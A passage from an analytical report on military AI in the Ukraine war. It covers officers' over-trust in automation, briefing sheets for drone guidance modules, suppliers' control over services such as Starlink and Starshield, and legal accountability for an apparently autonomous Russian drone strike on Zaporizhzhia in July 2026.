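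The experiment measured people's general background in AI, so it does not establish that a short course would make wary, uninformed officers overconfident. A lesson on how a particular system fails, which the experiment did not test, could well have the opposite effect. An army could find out cheaply by giving the lesson to half of its trainees and comparing how often each half accepts bad suggestions in a simulator.

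Neither experiment tested serving officers, who have training and face real consequences. They may resist bad advice better than volunteers do, but they may also be more tired and more used to following procedures. The best-known military case suggests that training may not protect them. In 2003, American crews of the Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet over Iraq, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the system worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software. Better-designed training might have taught them when to doubt it, although the accidents also had technical causes.

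The evidence on language models is mostly expert concern. Probasco and colleagues fear that officers will be tempted to use an assistant for untested tasks because it talks like a companion. They base this on demonstrations of American products, not on measurements of officers. The worry is reasonable for SPECTR, the chatbot Ukrainian combat units began testing in 2026, but it remains a prediction until someone measures how those units use it.

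### What Ukrainian experience shows so far

Ukrainian soldiers have unusually good ways to learn about their tools because they can question the makers directly, in a workshop or by phone. An American officer with a question about a foreign component might wait weeks for the answer that a Ukrainian pilot gets in five minutes.

These are opportunities to learn, but they don't show how much anyone has learned. Pilots usually discuss a fault with the supplier only after something has visibly gone wrong, so they will hear more about lost locks than about mislabelled minivans. The pilot who calls gets an explanation from the supplier's employee, and may pass it on to the rest of the crew but not to the battalion commander.

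Terminal guidance may worsen the problem by making flying easier. New pilots who rely on a module for the last 500 metres get less practice steering by hand, so they have less experience to use when deciding whether to trust a lock. This is an inference from how the modules work. Nobody has shown that it has caused a wrongful strike in Ukraine.

The defence ministry says that a human makes the final decision, but not what that person knows. It could find out by including three factual questions for commanders about their own modules in its next survey of the software that service members use, for example whether the pilot can still cancel after the link fails. If only half of them answered correctly, that would be the most useful published evidence on the subject. If nine in ten did, the ministry could fairly claim that much of the outside concern was misplaced.

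### A briefing that fits on one page

Probasco and colleagues wrote their three questions for decision support and explicitly excluded the terminal guidance of weapons, but the questions adapt easily to it. A unit commander with a new guidance module could learn most of what the law requires from six entries on one page. The module and all figures in this example are invented. The last column describes what the public material on Ukrainian modules suggests a supplier would provide.

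| Entry | Example | What the supplier tends to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keeps the drone on a vehicle that the pilot has locked. Does not check what the vehicle is. | The first sentence. The second is often blank. |
| Conditions tested | Daylight, dry weather, open fields, lock from 300–500 m. Not tested in towns, rain or at dusk. | Lock distance and a mention of combat use. The untested conditions are often blank. |
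| Error rates | With a second vehicle within 20 m, the tracker switched to it in 6 of 120 flights. | Hit rates, if anything. Wrong targets are often blank. |
| Signs of failure | The outline jumps or grows suddenly. After the link fails, the pilot will see no sign. | Probably in the pilot's instructions, less often in anything for commanders. |
| Last change | New tracking software on 3 October. The 120 flights used the previous version. | The date and the improvements. Whether the tests still apply is often blank. |
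| How to stop it | The pilot can release the lock while the link holds. After that, nobody can. | The control to press. The point of no return is often blank. |

The announcement of the AURA AI module is typical of the public material. It mentions combat tests but gives no count of failures. Some makers probably tell their customers more in private, but a maker that has never counted wrong targets can't supply that figure.

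The commander can use the filled-in sheet to decide when to allow target locks. In the example, the tracker switched vehicles in 5% of the flights with a second vehicle close by, but with only 120 flights, the true rate could be nearly 10%. If the unit planned 40 such attacks, the commander should expect about two drones, and possibly four, to leave their target for the vehicle next to it. This hardly matters along a trench line where the neighbouring vehicle is another Russian truck, but on a village street that vehicle might be an ambulance. The commander could forbid locks there whenever another vehicle is within 20 metres, use a drone controlled through a cable, or wait until the truck has left the village.

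The entry on the last change matters even more, because it shows that the 5% applies to software the unit no longer uses. Without that entry, the commander would have good reason to trust such a precise figure.

An entry marked "not known" is also useful, because the commander can treat it as a limit. If nobody knows how the module behaves in towns, the unit keeps it out of towns until someone finds out, or until the need is so urgent that the commander is willing to take the risk and put the reason in writing. If the entry is left empty, readers may assume there was nothing to report.

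The sheet would have drawbacks. Units would have to keep it out of Russian hands, like other technical documents. Somebody would also have to fill it in, and busy brigades would copy old sheets for new versions. The maker could explain what the module is for, how to tell when it is failing and how to stop it, because it designed the module, but it shouldn't be the only source for the error rates. The defence ministry's testers could add those, starting with the modules that units order most.

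## What suppliers control after delivery

A briefing sheet describes a product as it was when someone filled in the sheet. The supplier may still be able to change, restrict or switch off the product afterwards. A guidance module that carries all its software works in flight without its maker's involvement, but officers can log in to a platform on a company's servers only if the company cooperates each time.

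### Access, updates, limits and logs

Suppliers' most direct form of control is over access to the service. If a supplier closes an account, targeting officers lose their list of targets, perhaps in the middle of a battle. If it refuses to extend the service to a new area, the commander may be unable to attack there.

A supplier can also make a service worse without shutting it down. Gupta (2026), in the opinion article *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, calls this a "soft kill switch". Her examples are slower answers, lower accuracy and a return to an older model. She warns that a delay of 200 milliseconds could ruin a strike. That seems exaggerated for a headquarters platform, since a car at 50 km/h travels less than three metres in that time and terminal guidance runs on the drone's own computer. An unnoticed loss of accuracy would be more dangerous because officers would keep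 trusting the service. They could check for it by submitting the same thousand labelled pictures every morning and asking the supplier about any change in the score.

Suppliers control how their products behave after delivery through software updates. A commander can end up with software that nobody has tested if the supplier pushes an unwanted update, or with a module that Russian decoys already fool if the supplier refuses to provide one. India has a similar problem with its French Rafale fighters. According to Gupta, France withheld the source code for the radar and mission computer, so India needs French permission for any substantial modification, including fitting its own weapons.

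A supplier can limit how its product is used through a contract, the terms of service or the software itself, as when a language model refuses a request. Enforcing a limit can prevent a commander from using the product in a lawful attack. But a supplier that does nothing can also cause harm, because the enemy may be using the same product. In late 2025 a Russian unit used Starlink, which Ukrainian forces also use, to steer drones at moving vehicles on the Pokrovsk–Dnipro highway, a main Ukrainian supply route, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). On 5 February 2026 SpaceX, Starlink's American operator, cut off terminals not registered in Ukraine. The Polish research centre OSW (2026) reported that this disrupted Russian communications for several days and caused Ukrainian forces no serious problems.

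The supplier of a hosted platform may also hold the data and the logs, which record who searched for what and what the software returned. Without access to them, a commander can't check why the platform recommended a particular target. If the supplier is an American company, US authorities can compel it under the CLOUD Act to produce the data and logs, wherever they are stored.

### Starlink off Crimea

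The best-documented case of a supplier's decision affecting a Ukrainian operation involved Starlink, a communications service that only carried the signals and had no part in choosing the target. An army that uses an AI service on a company's servers depends on that company much as Ukraine depended on Starlink.

On the night of 16–17 September 2022, five uncrewed Ukrainian boats, each carrying 108 kg of explosives, approached Sevastopol to attack the Russian frigate Admiral Makarov. Their operators steered them through Starlink, but the boats lost their connection about 70 km from the frigate. Participants told the Ukrainian outlet Ukrainska Pravda that SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had switched it off, and that Mykhailo Fedorov failed to change his mind (Euromaidan Press' *UP*).

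Musk says SpaceX had never activated Starlink around Crimea, so it had nothing to switch off. In posts quoted by Fortune (2023), he described an emergency request to activate the service as far as Sevastopol and said agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". His biographer, Walter Isaacson, had first written that Musk secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 km of the Crimean coast. According to the fact-checking site Snopes (2023), Isaacson then corrected himself, writing that the Ukrainians had thought coverage reached Crimea, but it didn't, and Musk refused to extend it.

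The operators can reliably report that the boats lost their connection, but not why, because a boat loses its link just as suddenly when it leaves existing coverage as when somebody cuts the link. Isaacson's correction isn't independent evidence for Musk's version either, because Isaacson had been in contact with Musk during the crisis.

The distances also leave some doubt. A boat 70 km from a ship at Sevastopol can't be much more than 70 km from the coast, so the boats still had a connection about 30 km inside Isaacson's 100 km zone. Either coverage ended closer to the shore than he wrote, or somebody moved the boundary that night. SpaceX's coverage records could probably show which.

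All these accounts agree that Ukrainian officials asked for a connection and that SpaceX refused. Musk later added that US sanctions prohibited service in Crimea without government permission, and that he would have obeyed an order from the president. The US Treasury had not confirmed this reading of the sanctions when Snopes published its article. The accounts leave open whether the ultimate responsibility lay with the US government, whose sanctions may have already ruled out the connection, or with one businessman who mainly wanted to avoid escalation.

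The boats' developers responded by adding other communication channels, and Ukraine struck the Admiral Makarov six weeks later. Three people told Reuters that Musk had also ordered engineers to shut down coverage near Beryslav during Ukraine's Kherson counteroffensive that autumn, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. That would have meant withdrawing working service, which is harder to defend than refusing to extend it to Crimea.

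### The speed limits of October 2026

Ukraine now relies heavily on Starshield, the military version of Starlink. On 14 October 2026 Ukraine's command reported that drones were losing their Starshield connection above 160 km/h. The threshold fell to 60–80 km/h the next day and rose again a day later, according to Meduza. On 24 October the defence ministry said connections were working at more than 400 km/h (The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026)). Euronews' *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says* (2026) reported that the limit was back by 12 November.

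In a post quoted in Digi24's *Starlink se confruntă din nou cu restricții în Ucraina* (2026), President Zelenskyy put the new speed limit at 161 km/h and said it was letting jet-powered Russian drones through. The speeds involved support his claim, since an interceptor that has to stay below 161 km/h to keep its link would fall behind a drone flying at 400 km/h by about 4 km every minute.

It is still unclear who ordered the October limits. Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, while a senior US official said the president had never made such a request (The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*). Musk said the US government controls Starshield, but sources told the Wall Street Journal that he had ordered the restrictions himself, according to UNN's *Ukraine's contract for access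 to Starshield is nearing its end* (2026). At the time, President Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian refineries, which gives the White House a possible motive but doesn't prove it gave the order.

Musk did accept responsibility for a separate restriction on the commercial service. He wrote that Ukraine's military had broken Starlink's terms by using the service for "offensive drone strikes to kill people" and that SpaceX had closed "that loophole", as quoted in International Business Times' *Musk's Starlink Admission Sparks Global Race for Independent Satellite Networks*. In February 2023, SpaceX had already limited Ukraine's use of Starlink to steer drones.

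Ukraine received no explanation for the Starshield limits, and the Pentagon's inspector general rejected senators' request for an investigation. A Senate committee has since asked for documents to be preserved, so an explanation may still emerge. Until then, Ukrainian commanders can't tell whether to complain to a company or negotiate with a government.

Restrictions like these could also encourage more autonomy because, like jamming, they give drone makers a reason to let onboard software finish the attack. A supplier that limits the link to avoid taking part in strikes could therefore leave people with less control over those strikes.

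### What confidential agreements hide

By 2023 Palantir had signed memorandums with Ukraine's ministries of digital transformation, economy and education, according to UNITED24 Media. But the German Marshall Fund found that the company has confidential agreements with the government, and the public cannot tell from the ministries' names what each side owes the other.

Members of parliament who can't read the terms of Ukraine's agreements with Palantir can't judge how much the state depends on the company. They don't know whether Palantir may suspend its service, how much notice it must give, or whether it may keep Ukrainian data and use it to improve products for other customers. The agreements may also settle who pays if a software error contributes to a wrongful strike. When an official promises that Ukraine controls its own data, the public can't tell whether the contract guarantees that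 control or whether it depends on the company's goodwill.

Ukraine's government has good reasons to hide which sources supply a platform's data and where its servers are, but those reasons apply much less to a notice period or a clause on data ownership. It could publish such clauses and let a parliamentary committee read the rest in a closed session. A committee may already have done so, but voters can't know without a public record.

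Secrecy also makes it harder to judge a company's reliability. Bienvenue and colleagues report two analysts' concern that firms providing essential digital services could shift their allegiance if they saw better business elsewhere. There is no evidence that Palantir plans to do this in Ukraine, and a strong contract would make its intentions less important.

### When the supplier has no control

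A company that sells small computers through ordinary shops has little control over them after the sale. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that its Jetson Orin modules are consumer-grade products, that they are not available in Russia, and that many resellers offer used ones. Nvidia can act against a customer who breaks US export rules only after identifying that customer.

Export controls are less effective for small AI modules such as the Jetson Orin than for larger chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the US controls on data-centre AI chips don't cover these modules. Shipping them to Russia is still illegal, because separate US rules restrict a far wider range of electronics for that country. But a dealer elsewhere can buy them without attracting much attention. An order for a thousand of the cheapest modules would cost about $249,000 and look like one from a robotics company or a large university.

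Nvidia could in theory require each module to connect to its servers from time to time and disable those it found in Russian weapons. But Ukraine uses the same module in reconnaissance drones, and Nvidia, or a government that put pressure on it, could then disable those as well. Modules that had to check in would also be less useful in places without an internet connection, including most of the front.

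Free vision models are even harder to control because anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep it. A Ukrainian engineer who builds on one doesn't have to worry that the developer will withdraw it, but nobody has promised to fix its faults or to warn the units whose drones use it.

Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argue that developers of civilian AI bear some responsibility for its use in war, because people answer for what they could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not they intended it, and such use is now easy to foresee. To the objection that we don't blame a hammer's maker for an assault, they reply that AI can strengthen almost every other technology, and that developers can reduce their responsibility by taking precautions.

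The three proposed measures are testing a model for military uses before release, hiding a digital watermark in its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and monitoring and reporting its use in conflicts. The watermark would be the most useful for a downloaded model. If investigators recovered an unencrypted drone computer, the watermark might show which public model the builders had started from, but it wouldn't stop the drone. Monitoring works well only when the model runs on the developer's own servers.

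### Safeguard or private veto

In a dispute outside Ukraine that involved AI directly, the Pentagon designated the American AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security in March 2026. Anthropic had tried to bar the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. Gupta writes that the government ended its contracts with Anthropic and that a rival, OpenAI, stepped in within hours. Anthropic sued and won a preliminary injunction in California, but an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation while a parallel case continued. By June Anthropic was talking to the White House again.

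In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company doesn't provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. He also said the company's review had relied on its own business records and hadn't looked at the customer's data.

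People who see such limits as a safeguard can point out that governments sometimes break the law or leave it vague, and that a supplier may be one of the few outsiders able to object. In Ukraine, where the digital ministry has ruled out proposing regulation of defence AI, a supplier's terms might be the only written restriction that goes beyond the law of armed conflict. The Microsoft case shows the weakness of this safeguard, because a company that respects its customers' privacy may not learn of abuse until journalists report it.

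The opposing view is that voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. Musk may have been right that an attack on the Russian fleet risked a wider war, but Ukraine's leaders were answerable for that judgement and he wasn't. A company can also tighten or loosen its rules for commercial reasons. If every supplier had a veto, an army could lose the means to carry out a lawful defence because several firms objected for different reasons.

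The power a limit gives a supplier depends largely on when the customer learns of it and whether the customer has an alternative. The Pentagon knew what Anthropic objected to and quickly found another supplier, so Anthropic could refuse to take part but couldn't stop the Pentagon from using AI. Ukraine's boat operators discovered their supplier's limit at sea, when they had no other link. A restriction that a supplier publishes before the sale is much easier to defend than one that appears during an operation.

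Some limits could also rest on test results instead of a company's values. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former AI chief of an American intelligence agency proposes that developers and the Pentagon design tests together and approve each model for specific uses. A supplier could then refuse autonomous targeting because its model had never passed a test for it. Tests wouldn't settle the argument over surveillance, since a model that works perfectly can still be used for something wrong.

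Governments sometimes hold this power too. Gupta argues that AI companies answer to their home governments, whatever their principles, and that a foreign military has none of the legal remedies Anthropic had. If Reuters' sources are right about the Starshield order, Ukraine's elected government faced a veto from another elected government through a company's network.

### Reducing dependence

In escrow, a neutral third party holds a copy of a product's source code and releases it if the supplier fails or withdraws. This helps if the supplier goes bankrupt but is much less useful in a crisis, because a release that takes a month is too late for an operation planned for the same night. For an AI product, the deposit would also have to include the trained model, the training data and the tools for building new versions. Even then, Ukraine would have to find engineers who understood them. Escrow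 would not help with a satellite service, because the code is useless without the satellites.

Hosting the software on Ukraine's own servers is a stronger protection against a sudden cut-off. But Russia can bomb servers in Ukraine, which is why Delta's are abroad. Foreign data centres aren't always safe either. In 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon's in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Keeping copies in two countries would reduce the danger. Ukraine would also have to hold the encryption keys, because the CLOUD Act applies to providers under US jurisdiction wherever they store the data.

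Local hosting also removes most of the supplier's ability to notice misuse. A ministry that takes over the logs should therefore give someone outside the unit the right to inspect them, because otherwise nothing replaces the weak check the supplier provided.

The cheapest remedy is to require the ministry's approval for updates. The contract would let units keep the old version, and oblige the supplier to support it, until the ministry's testers had run the new one on their library of recorded video. Security fixes could be installed immediately and tested afterwards, because waiting for a test would leave a known vulnerability open to Russian hackers.

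Domestic alternatives such as Delta give the state more power over the software, but rarely over everything it depends on. Gupta notes that South Korea's national AI project, part of a $75 billion programme, still runs on Nvidia chips. A Ukrainian company's module with a Chinese sensor also depends on a foreign supplier. However, a chip that a unit already owns keeps working after a dispute with the seller, so foreign parts are a smaller risk than a foreign service as long as spares are in stock.

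Satellites take longest to replace. Tucker and Lawrence reported in December that militaries were urgently looking for alternatives (*Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*, 2026). The EU plans to begin launching IRIS², a secure government network, in 2029, and the Finnish company ICEYE and Nokia plan to begin launching theirs in 2028, according to International Business Times. Ukraine's Starshield contract ends in mid-2027, before either network's planned first launches. Existing networks such as OneWeb might cover part of the gap.

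The boats' developers concluded that several links are better than one, but this is true only if the links fail for different reasons. If each of three links fails independently on one mission in ten, all three fail together on one mission in a thousand. If they all need permission from the US government, a single order can still cut off all three.

Gupta wants contracts to forbid suppliers from withdrawing a service during active conflict and to require them to disclose important changes. A complete ban on withdrawal would go too far, because it would force a company in Microsoft's position to keep serving a unit it believed was abusing its product. A better clause would require 30 days' notice and a written reason from a named official, with an exception if an agreed outside reviewer found evidence of unlawful use. Ukraine may have too little bargaining power to get this clause alone. Poland,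 which pays about $50 million a year for Starlink in Ukraine, could ask for it in its own contract.

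## Who answers for a wrongful strike

A contract can settle what a supplier owes its customer, but it doesn't protect the people a drone hits. When civilians die, investigators have to trace responsibility back through everyone who built, programmed, aimed and launched the weapon. The attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is a good test case because Ukrainian investigators say they have read the software's instructions, and because someone still had to choose the petrol station as a target.

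### The attack of 6 July

Russia had been attacking Ukrainian petrol stations since late June. TSN (2026), a Ukrainian news outlet, described the attacks as a response to Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian refineries and on tankers taking fuel to occupied territory. One attack killed a woman in the Dnipropetrovsk region on the night of 3 July, and another killed a man in the Kharkiv region on 5 July. The next morning, drones hit stations in the city of Zaporizhzhia and wounded five people, including an 11-year-old boy.

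In the attack that became famous, a Molniya dived towards a petrol station, failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student. Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, later died of their wounds, according to Censor.NET's summary of the *New York Times* investigation.

Reports from the day itself differ. That evening RegioNews (2026), citing the regional administration, wrote that a drone had struck the station grounds, killing an 18-year-old woman and a 41-year-old man and wounding nine others. Early reports often get ages and tolls wrong, but the point of impact matters more, because a hit on the station would mean that the drone worked roughly as intended, while a hit on the building would mean that it failed on the way. The later version is more likely, since investigators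 had seven weeks to examine the scene. However, several drones attacked stations that day, so the two versions may describe different explosions. A map of where each drone came down would show whether they do.

Ukrainian forces also shot down 58 drones over Zaporizhzhia that day, including Molniyas, according to Irtafax (2026). The downed drones gave investigators plenty of wreckage, but they also make it harder to link a particular computer to a particular death.

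### What was read and what was inferred

Investigators have not published the terrain images or the list of object types they say they read from the unencrypted modules. Accounts differ on which drones the data came from. Meduza cites officials who said the computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, while The Insider reports that the computers came from the wreckage of other drones. If The Insider is right, the argument that the fatal drone worked the same way depends on its similar design and its place in the same silent group of about six aircraft.

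The accounts also differ on which objects the drones' computers had learned to recognise. Most mention propane tanks, but Censor.NET says petrol stations. A drone that looks for propane tanks picks an aim point within a station that a person has chosen, but one that looks for petrol stations might dive at a different station from the one its crew intended. That would leave much more of the decision to the software.

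The missing antennas and the radio silence suggest that nobody was steering the drone, but it is much less certain that its software had already picked a tank when it crashed. The drone never reached the station, so it may still have been following its programmed route when it hit the building. In that case, these people died in a navigation accident on the way to a target that a person had chosen. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports experts' view that these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. The drone's design supports that description more than the available evidence about its last seconds does.

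Nvidia confirmed that the photographed computers were its Jetson Orins, but not what software they ran or who installed it. Everything else about the drone comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists, including the chosen station, the contents of the code and the claim that Russia had been testing the system since May. Tom's Hardware quotes Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, as saying that "machines are making decisions to strike". He may be right, but he is a commander on one side of the war, and his statement would not replace a copy of the code in court.

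### What Russia has said

Russia's defence ministry has been open about the campaign. On 30 June it announced that drones had destroyed 25 petrol stations, and named Zaporizhzhia among the places hit, according to Gazeta.ru (2026). A week later the ministry's count had passed 35 in 12 days, according to *ВС России за 12 дней уничтожили более 35 АЗС, использовавшихся ВСУ* (2026), an article by the Russian news agency Prime. The article's title describes the stations as used by Ukraine's armed forces. News.ru (2026) reported that the ministry called its wider strikes on the night of 6 July retaliation against military and "near-military" sites.

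On 25 July the ministry said the stations it was hitting had been actively used to refuel army vehicles, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT (2026). Five days later the ministry commented on more strikes with a pun that roughly means "filled up with a bit of fire", according to RIA Novosti (2026).

Russia does not appear to have responded to the claim about AI or explained the three deaths. Its silence proves nothing either way. But the ministry's boasts show that the Russian armed forces were attacking petrol stations on purpose, which makes it very hard to argue that the idea came from a computer malfunction.

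### Why the choice of a petrol station comes first

Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, an object is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. A petrol station can meet this test. Sergei Lebedev, a pro-Russian underground organiser quoted by Gazeta.ru on 14 July, argued that trucks, pickups and drone crews' vehicles fill up at ordinary stations. He claimed Russia had attacked more than 200 of them, a figure nobody has verified.

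His argument is reasonable for a station where army trucks refuel, but it doesn't justify attacking petrol stations in general, because the test applies to each one separately. The ministry's phrase about military use covers 35 stations at once and gives no evidence for any of them. A prosecutor would therefore start by asking what the Russian planners knew about this station in Zaporizhzhia.

If the crew knew that their intended target served only civilians, they committed a war crime when they launched the drone. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilian objects, even if the attack fails. It would make little difference whether the software later selected a tank, a pump or nothing.

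Even if army vehicles used the station, the attack could still be unlawful. The planners had to weigh the expected civilian harm and take feasible precautions, and most of the relevant choices did not involve AI. They chose the time of day and the direction of approach. Because of Ukraine's curfew, few customers would have been there at night, although more people would have been asleep in the building next door. A route over open ground might have avoided the building.

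Software matters only at this point. A pilot with a working video link might have seen the wall in time, or noticed people below and called off the attack. Whoever launched a drone without a link gave up both chances and had to compensate beforehand, for example by choosing a safer route. Aiming at propane tanks also counts against the planners, because they had reason to expect a larger explosion than the warhead alone would cause, and a burning tank could injure people well beyond the pumps.

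### Everyone who might answer

The table lists the main legal routes to accountability. Its entries on individuals use the Rome Statute, but Ukrainian courts could also try individuals under Ukraine's criminal code.

| Who | Legal basis | What a prosecutor or claimant must prove about their state of mind | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch crew | Direct commission of a war crime | They meant to attack a civilian object, or knew that clearly excessive harm would follow | Orders, the mission file and what the crew heard about the station |
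| Commander | Ordering the attack, or command responsibility | Intent if they ordered it. For command responsibility, they knew or should have known of subordinates' crimes. | Strike orders, reports of earlier deaths and any response to them |
| Person who chose the object types | Joint commission or assistance | They knew what attacks the list would serve and meant to contribute | Dated versions of the list and messages about it |
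| Software's authors | Assistance | They acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime | Contracts, training images and warnings about failures |
| Chip maker | Export-control and civil law | Knowledge or carelessness, depending on the law | Serial numbers and sales records |
| Russian state | Article 91 of Additional Protocol I | Usually nothing beyond what the broken rule requires | Proof that Russian forces carried out the attack and broke the law |

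The launch crew carried out the strike but may have known the least about the target. If an intelligence officer told them that the station fuelled tanks, and they honestly believed it, they did not intend to attack a civilian object. A manifestly unlawful order does not excuse them, but a false briefing can, because it changes what they thought they were doing. The briefing could therefore matter more to their case than the software.

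Ukrainian authorities opened a criminal case for violation of the laws and customs of war combined with murder, Irtafax reported. Ukraine can try absent defendants, but it first has to identify them, and nobody has publicly named the crew.

Prosecutors may not need the crew's names to charge senior officers. In 2024 the ICC issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians, including Sergei Shoigu, the former defence minister, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, over missile strikes on Ukraine's power network. The warrants concern a campaign of strikes, and prosecutors could treat the strikes on petrol stations as a campaign too. The court has jurisdiction because the attacks took place in Ukraine, even though Russia is not a member. It has not been able to arrest any of the four.

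Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be liable for crimes they didn't order. Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies this to crimes by forces under a commander's effective control, if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and didn't take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Ukrainian media reported the deaths of 3 and 5 July before the attack on Zaporizhzhia, so a commander running the campaign had reason to ask what was going wrong. The deaths alone don't prove that subordinates had committed crimes, since a lawful attack can kill civilians. But a commander who asked for an inquiry and changed the tactics would have a much stronger defence than one who did neither.

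Either a soldier preparing the mission or an engineer in a workshop may have put propane tanks on the list. A soldier who chose them for attacks on particular stations took part in planning those attacks. An engineer who added them months earlier, along with tanks and radar stations, could argue that he expected the army to use the list only against military fuel depots. A dated copy of the list could show which happened.

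Several groups probably wrote the software. Somebody adapted a vision model to an attack drone, and somebody else may have released that model for general use years before. At the ICC, a person who assists a crime must act for the purpose of facilitating it to be liable, which rules out nearly everyone who worked on the general-use model. Some other courts have required only knowledge, which would make it easier to convict an engineer who kept delivering updates after learning that the drones were hitting ordinary petrol stations.

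Nvidia is even further from liability. The ICC can try only people, not companies, and there is no evidence that anyone at Nvidia knew about this drone. A Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes because he had sold Saddam Hussein's government the raw material for mustard gas, knowing what it was for. He dealt directly with the user and sold the chemical in quantities that had no plausible peaceful purpose. By contrast, Nvidia's $249 robot computer is sold through resellers and has plausible peaceful uses.

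Civil courts may require less proof. In December 2025 Ukrainian victims sued Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and a distributor in Texas, arguing that the companies had negligently let their chips reach Russian weapon makers. The victims don't have to prove that anyone wanted the attacks, but they still have to show that reasonable checks would have kept the chips away from Russia. That will be hard to show for a second-hand product, though a serial number could help if it identifies the first buyer.

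### What the state owes

Under Article 91 a state is responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". The hardest problem in the criminal cases is working out whether the planner, the engineer or the crew made the mistake. A claimant against Russia doesn't have to do this, since all of them acted for the state. Russia also can't avoid responsibility by blaming its own software.

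In practice, it is hard to find a court that can hear a claim over a wrongful strike. Russia left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, so the European Court of Human Rights can't hear a claim against Russia over a strike in 2026. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction in some form, and no treaty gives it general jurisdiction over violations of the laws of war.

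The most realistic route is the Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023 to record losses since the full-scale invasion. It covers damage from Russia's internationally wrongful acts, and the invasion was one, so the families of the three victims would probably not have to prove that this attack broke the rules on targeting or show how the drone chose its target. But the register only records claims. A separate commission has to decide them, and somebody has to find the money to pay them.

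The same rules apply to Ukraine's own autonomous weapons. Former minister Fedorov said the tests in Crimea had killed no civilians, according to Censor.NET. If a future strike kills civilians, Ukraine would be responsible as a state, but the ICC might be unable to try the people involved. When Ukraine joined the court in 2025, it declared that for seven years it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its nationals. Until 2032, the investigation would therefore fall mainly to Ukrainian prosecutors, who would need records from their own army.

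### The argument that nobody is responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a "responsibility gap" for learning machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied it to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the civilians it kills. He thinks nobody can fairly answer for what an autonomous weapon chooses, least of all programmers who warned the army about the risk, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

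One objection is that we can blame a commander for choosing to use a weapon he can't predict. An officer who fires an inaccurate rocket into a town is still to blame even if he couldn't tell which house it would hit. Sparrow anticipated this objection, but thought that a machine with real autonomy was more like a soldier than a rocket, so its decisions would come between the officer and the harm.

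His argument about such future machines doesn't fit the Molniya. According to the investigators, people gave the drone a place and a kind of object, and the software matched pictures. The drone is therefore much more like a rocket with an unusual aiming method than a soldier who changes his mind.

*Mind the Gap* (Human Rights Watch, 2015) makes a more legal version of the argument. Command responsibility requires a subordinate to commit a crime, and a machine can't commit one because it has no intentions. If a robot kills civilians by itself, there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent. This is a good point about the doctrine, but most armies will have a human crew between the commander and the machine, as Russia presumably did here. If the crew commit a crime by launching the drone, the commander can be liable for failing to stop them. The commander can also be directly liable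 for ordering the launch.

States have accepted this reply in principle. In 2019 the parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons agreed that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". That statement mostly describes what courts should do, and it doesn't help a court that can't establish who knew what.

These replies leave part of the gap open. Suppose everyone involved was reasonably careful, the tests were sound, the station was a lawful target, and the drone still flew into a building because of a fault nobody had seen before. No individual would be guilty of a war crime. The same is true when a well-made shell lands short, so the gap isn't unique to AI. But such accidents may happen more often if armies launch thousands of drones whose rare failures nobody has measured. In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed that states should pay for such accidents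 without anyone having to prove a crime. For these cases, that is a much better answer than looking for a culprit, although it deters careless officers only if their government passes the cost on to them.

### Proving what anyone knew

Cases are harder when somebody probably did act wrongly but a court can't prove it. In the Rome Statute, knowledge of a consequence means awareness that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. ICC judges have read this as something close to certainty, so accepting a risk is not enough. The Yugoslavia tribunal was less strict in 2003, when it convicted General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo and held that attacking civilians "wilfully" could include recklessness.

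The stricter test may favour drone crews over their commanders. Suppose that one flight in 60 crashes into a building and kills someone. A crew that launches one drone has a less than 2% chance of causing such a crash, so the death is far from certain. A commander who orders 200 flights should expect about three fatal crashes and can be almost certain of at least one, since the chance is about 97%. A court would still have to decide whether near-certainty about a series of flights counts as knowledge about each attack, and whether the deaths were excessive.

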